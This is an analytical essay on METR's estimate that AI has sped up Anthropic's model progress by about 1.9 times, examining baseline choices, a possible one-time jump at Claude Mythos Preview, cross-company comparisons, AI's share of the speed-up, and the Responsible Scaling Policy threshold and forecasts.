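All three distributions give similar results for models that score near 50%, but they disagree about models near the top. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the choice of distribution probably affects the recent slope more than the earlier one. In the extreme case, where all the earlier progress took place near 50% and all the recent progress between 90% and 95%, a factor of 1.9 under the logistic distribution would become 1.5 under the normal distribution and 2.7 under the third. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wider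 still, but METR may have used different alternatives.

*Specification-curve analysis* is a general method for studying such choices. A specification is one complete set of choices, such as a start date, a breakpoint and a rule for including models. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination, and plots the results from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which options produced each one. *Multiverse analysis* is similar but focuses on the ways to prepare the data. Both methods show whether a conclusion holds under most reasonable choices and which choice affects it most.

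A small version is possible with the record scores on Epoch AI's public index. Each factor below comes from two straight lines, one joining the first model to the model at the breakpoint and the other joining that model to the last one:

| Baseline starts with | Breakpoint | Factor if the data end with Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Factor if they end with Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
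| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | GPT-5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-5 Pro | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| o1-mini | GPT-5 Pro | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The twelve factors run from 0.9, a slight slowdown, to 2.3, with a median of about 1.5. The factor depends most on which model starts the baseline, averaging 1.9 with GPT-4 and 1.2 with Claude 3 Opus. Moving the breakpoint by two months raises the average from 1.3 to 1.7, because GPT-5 Pro barely beat GPT-5. The figures are rough, since each slope is based on two models and Epoch AI changed its scoring method before Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

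The share of specifications in a specification curve that give a result can't be read as the probability that the result is true. If 9 of 12 specifications give a factor below 1.8, that doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the true factor is below 1.8. The analyst could change that share by adding near-copies of one specification, and some specifications deserve more trust than others. METR's range is most useful for testing whether progress sped up at all. Even the lowest published factor is above 1, so every alternative shows a speed-up, though not all of them show that progress doubled.

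### Why a slow baseline raises the factor

The baseline slope is the smaller of the two, so an error in it changes the ratio more than an equal error in the recent slope. An error of 2 points a year in the recent slope would put the ratio between 1.8 and 2.1, while the same error in the baseline would put it between 1.7 and 2.2. This also helps explain why METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, since dividing by a baseline slope that may be too small can produce a very large ratio.

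These are the factors that different baselines would give if the recent slope stayed at 29 points a year:

| Baseline slope (points a year) | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| 13 | 2.2 |
| 15 (METR's figure) | 1.9 |
| 17 | 1.7 |
| 19 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 1.4 |

METR acknowledged that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Epoch AI's public scores suggest that this period was slow for Anthropic compared with its rivals. Claude 3 Opus took the record at about the time METR's baseline begins, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took it again in June 2024. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic then set no records up to September 2025, while OpenAI set four and Google one. If a company is ahead when the baseline starts and behind when it ends, its slope over that period is lower than the industry's.

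Anthropic's actual earlier pace, even if it was slow, is the right baseline for measuring how much faster the company is moving now. But a period when one company fell behind is a poor baseline for measuring how much faster AI research can go now than before, and the factor of 1.9 is probably too high for that purpose.

### A jump at Mythos or a steeper slope

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published similar ratios in the system cards it issues with new models, and these ratios changed a good deal over 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an estimate of about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model, Anthropic's smallest type, and one of at least 1.5 from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5.

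The early ratios depended on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new type above Opus. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about 5.1 months ahead of the trend. Suppose a second line leaves the first at the breakpoint and passes through Mythos Preview $T$ months later. The acceleration factor is then

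$$A = 1 + \frac{5.1}{T}$$

A breakpoint two months before Mythos Preview, at about the release of Claude Opus 4.6, gives a factor of 3.6. A breakpoint four months before gives 2.3, and one six months before, in October 2025, gives 1.9. All three use the same score, so the entire difference comes from the breakpoint.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's card, lists other weaknesses. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, the result depended on which benchmarks Anthropic selected, and few models and tests connected its internal results to the public ones.

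Claude Opus 4.7 made a change of pace look less likely. It came out after Mythos Preview but scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. A frontier series would leave it out because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Mowshowitz considers it valid to read the public scores as showing a one-time step with Mythos and otherwise the same pace.

A step like that can look much like a speed-up. Suppose Anthropic's models kept improving by 15 points a year after October 2025, apart from a single jump of 5.8 points halfway through the next 12 months. If the models were evenly spread over those 12 months, a separate line fitted to them would be 1.6 times as steep as the old one, and a line that had to join the old one at the breakpoint would be 1.4 times as steep. A jump with no lasting change of pace could therefore produce much of METR's factor.

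The unreleased models are the main evidence against a one-time jump. After such a jump, scores should rise at the old rate from a higher level, but METR found that newer unreleased models kept improving faster than that. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) agrees that these scores rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump combined with a steeper slope fits them quite well.

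dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. One version follows Anthropic's largest type of model, first Opus and then Mythos. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. Another version delays the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, on the grounds that a better research assistant needs time to affect the next model. That gives a ratio of 1.69.

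These lower ratios seem to come mostly from a steeper baseline. The redrawn Mythos trends rise by 27 to 29 points a year, nearly the same as METR's 29, so a ratio of 1.6 to 1.7 implies an earlier slope of about 16 to 18 points a year instead of 15. An earlier trend that runs until Mythos includes some of the models that METR counts in the fast period, which would make it steeper.

On their own, the recent Opus models improve by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. The two trends can't both continue for long, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up partly because Anthropic can train it on Mythos's outputs. If so, the Opus trend overstates how fast Anthropic's best models are improving.

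After comparing the graphs, dprkay guessed that progress is now about twice as fast but was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. The data can't easily test this, because doing so would require detecting a change in the speed-up itself, and the error bars on the scores are large. dprkay also acknowledged that the whole pattern might be noise that happens to match what people expected.

### One company and the industry

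The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 exaggerates Anthropic's speed-up. If its models are less tuned to benchmarks, other companies' scores are a poor basis for judging Anthropic, and 1.9 may be more accurate than 1.4.

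The published results don't show which explanation is right. Adding other companies' models can affect the factor because their results change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks and may also be included in the trend. The public index gives a similar figure of 1.5 if the baseline runs from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro and the recent period ends with Claude Fable 5.2. But it gives only 1.2 if the data end with Claude Fable 5, so the close match is partly luck.

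Another reason for the gap may be that companies adopt the same advance at different times. The online writer nostalgebraist has objected that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different dates. On this view, Anthropic's scores may have started rising faster because the company was late to adopt the reasoning training that sped up the industry's trend in 2024.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each improve by 15 points a year, and a new training method adds another 10 points in the year a company adopts it. The first company adopts it in year one and the second in year two. The second company's pace rises from 15 points to 25 in year two, an acceleration factor of 1.7. But the best score in the industry rises by only 15 points that year, because the second company is catching up with the first. An analyst who studied only the second company would see a speed-up that the first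 company had already gone through a year earlier.

Anthropic fell behind on Epoch AI's index after the first reasoning models, and the factor is smaller when all developers are included, both of which fit this objection. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's breakpoint. For the objection to hold, Anthropic must have expanded this kind of training much later than it first used it. Catching up also can't explain why a company moves ahead, and Anthropic has since taken the record with Claude Fable 5 and again with Claude Fable 5.2.

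OpenAI's best ECI score rose by about 17 points a year from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, a period that includes its switch to reasoning models. Anthropic's AECI has recently risen by 29 points a year. Points on the two indices may not be equivalent, but if they are close, a delayed version of OpenAI's speed-up would explain only part of Anthropic's. That explanation is stronger for the first months after October 2025, when METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance mattered a great deal.

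A direct test would repeat the analysis for each company, including unreleased models. If OpenAI and Google also sped up after October 2025, a late start at Anthropic would be an unlikely explanation. METR's assessment doesn't include scores for other companies' unreleased models.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The acceleration factor compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed. METR therefore distinguishes three growth rates, as 9bow explains. The historical rate is the rate before the trend changed, the current rate is the rate in October 2026, and the counterfactual rate is the rate Anthropic would have achieved in October 2026 without using AI. In METR's invented example, a quantity used to double every year, now grows ninefold every year, and would grow threefold without AI. It grows $\log 9/\log 2 = 3.2$ times as fast as before, but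 only $\log 9/\log 3 = 2$ times as fast as it would without AI.

Nobody can observe how fast progress would be without AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and called this judgment substantially uncertain. The AECI's rate of increase rose by 14 points a year, so AI's share would be about 11 points. Without AI, the index would rise by about 18 points a year, which means AI would be making progress 1.6 times as fast.

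The 80% figure applies to October 2026, not the whole year before it. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The bend at the start of the fast period is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect. In the spring, Anthropic attributed the upward bend at Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers, according to the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes.

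METR's clearest published reason for crediting AI with the speed-up is its confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But dprkay points out that this might rule out only a lasting change in the growth of compute, and not a single unusually large model. Even if compute were ruled out completely, hiring, better training data and new methods invented by people would still be possible explanations.

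The Anthropic staff METR interviewed disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. One researcher favoured a different cause, which the published version describes only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

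In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A 12-fold personal speed-up is also compatible with a much smaller speed-up in model progress, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models depend on computing power as well as better methods, and better methods depend on experiments as well as labour. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Labour has to grow by roughly the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times, and by perhaps 10 times as the easier discoveries run out.

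Cotra's calculation shows that the poll and the factor of two can both be right, but it isn't independent evidence for either, since it assumes that AI doubled progress. It also makes the doubling more surprising, because a modest gain in productivity would not be enough to cause it. For the same reason, METR had not expected so large an acceleration.

The rest of METR's case for crediting AI is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists several missing items, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its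 computing power between capabilities and safety.

Outsiders can therefore examine the AECI trend, at least from a graph, but they have to trust METR about its cause. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions, which is a reason to give its judgment some weight. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

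### The twofold threshold and the forecasts

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company responds to dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra reads it, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the speed-up plausibly come from AI automating that research.

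The policy's first condition uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, which is stricter than the baseline METR used, the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained 18 points a year for part of that period, it would need 36 points a year to meet the threshold, and 29 would be only 1.6 times the baseline. The result also depends on how long a rate must last to count as sustained, because shorter periods produce more extreme rates. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

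Even with METR's baseline, the AECI can't show whether the factor is above or below two. The statistical interval extends well to either side of two, and the range across assumptions is wider. But small differences around two changed what Anthropic told the public, because it had to describe its position in words.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

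The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

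The policy also allows Anthropic to act on expected progress, which avoids some of the measurement problem. In its stock-market filing in early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The decision therefore did not depend on whether the measured factor was 1.9 or 2.1.

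Forecasters moved their predictions substantially earlier in response to the same number. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped Anthropic up 1.7-fold, which puts the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected faster progress than the others, had given a 50% chance that AI systems able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All of the forecasters now think such systems will probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

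Their 1.7 depends on both of METR's estimates. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and $2/1.2$ is about 1.7. If the overall factor were 1.4, the same calculation would give 1.3, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up that, according to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. How surprising METR's result is therefore depends largely on whether 1.9 or 1.4 is the better estimate of Anthropic's overall speed-up.
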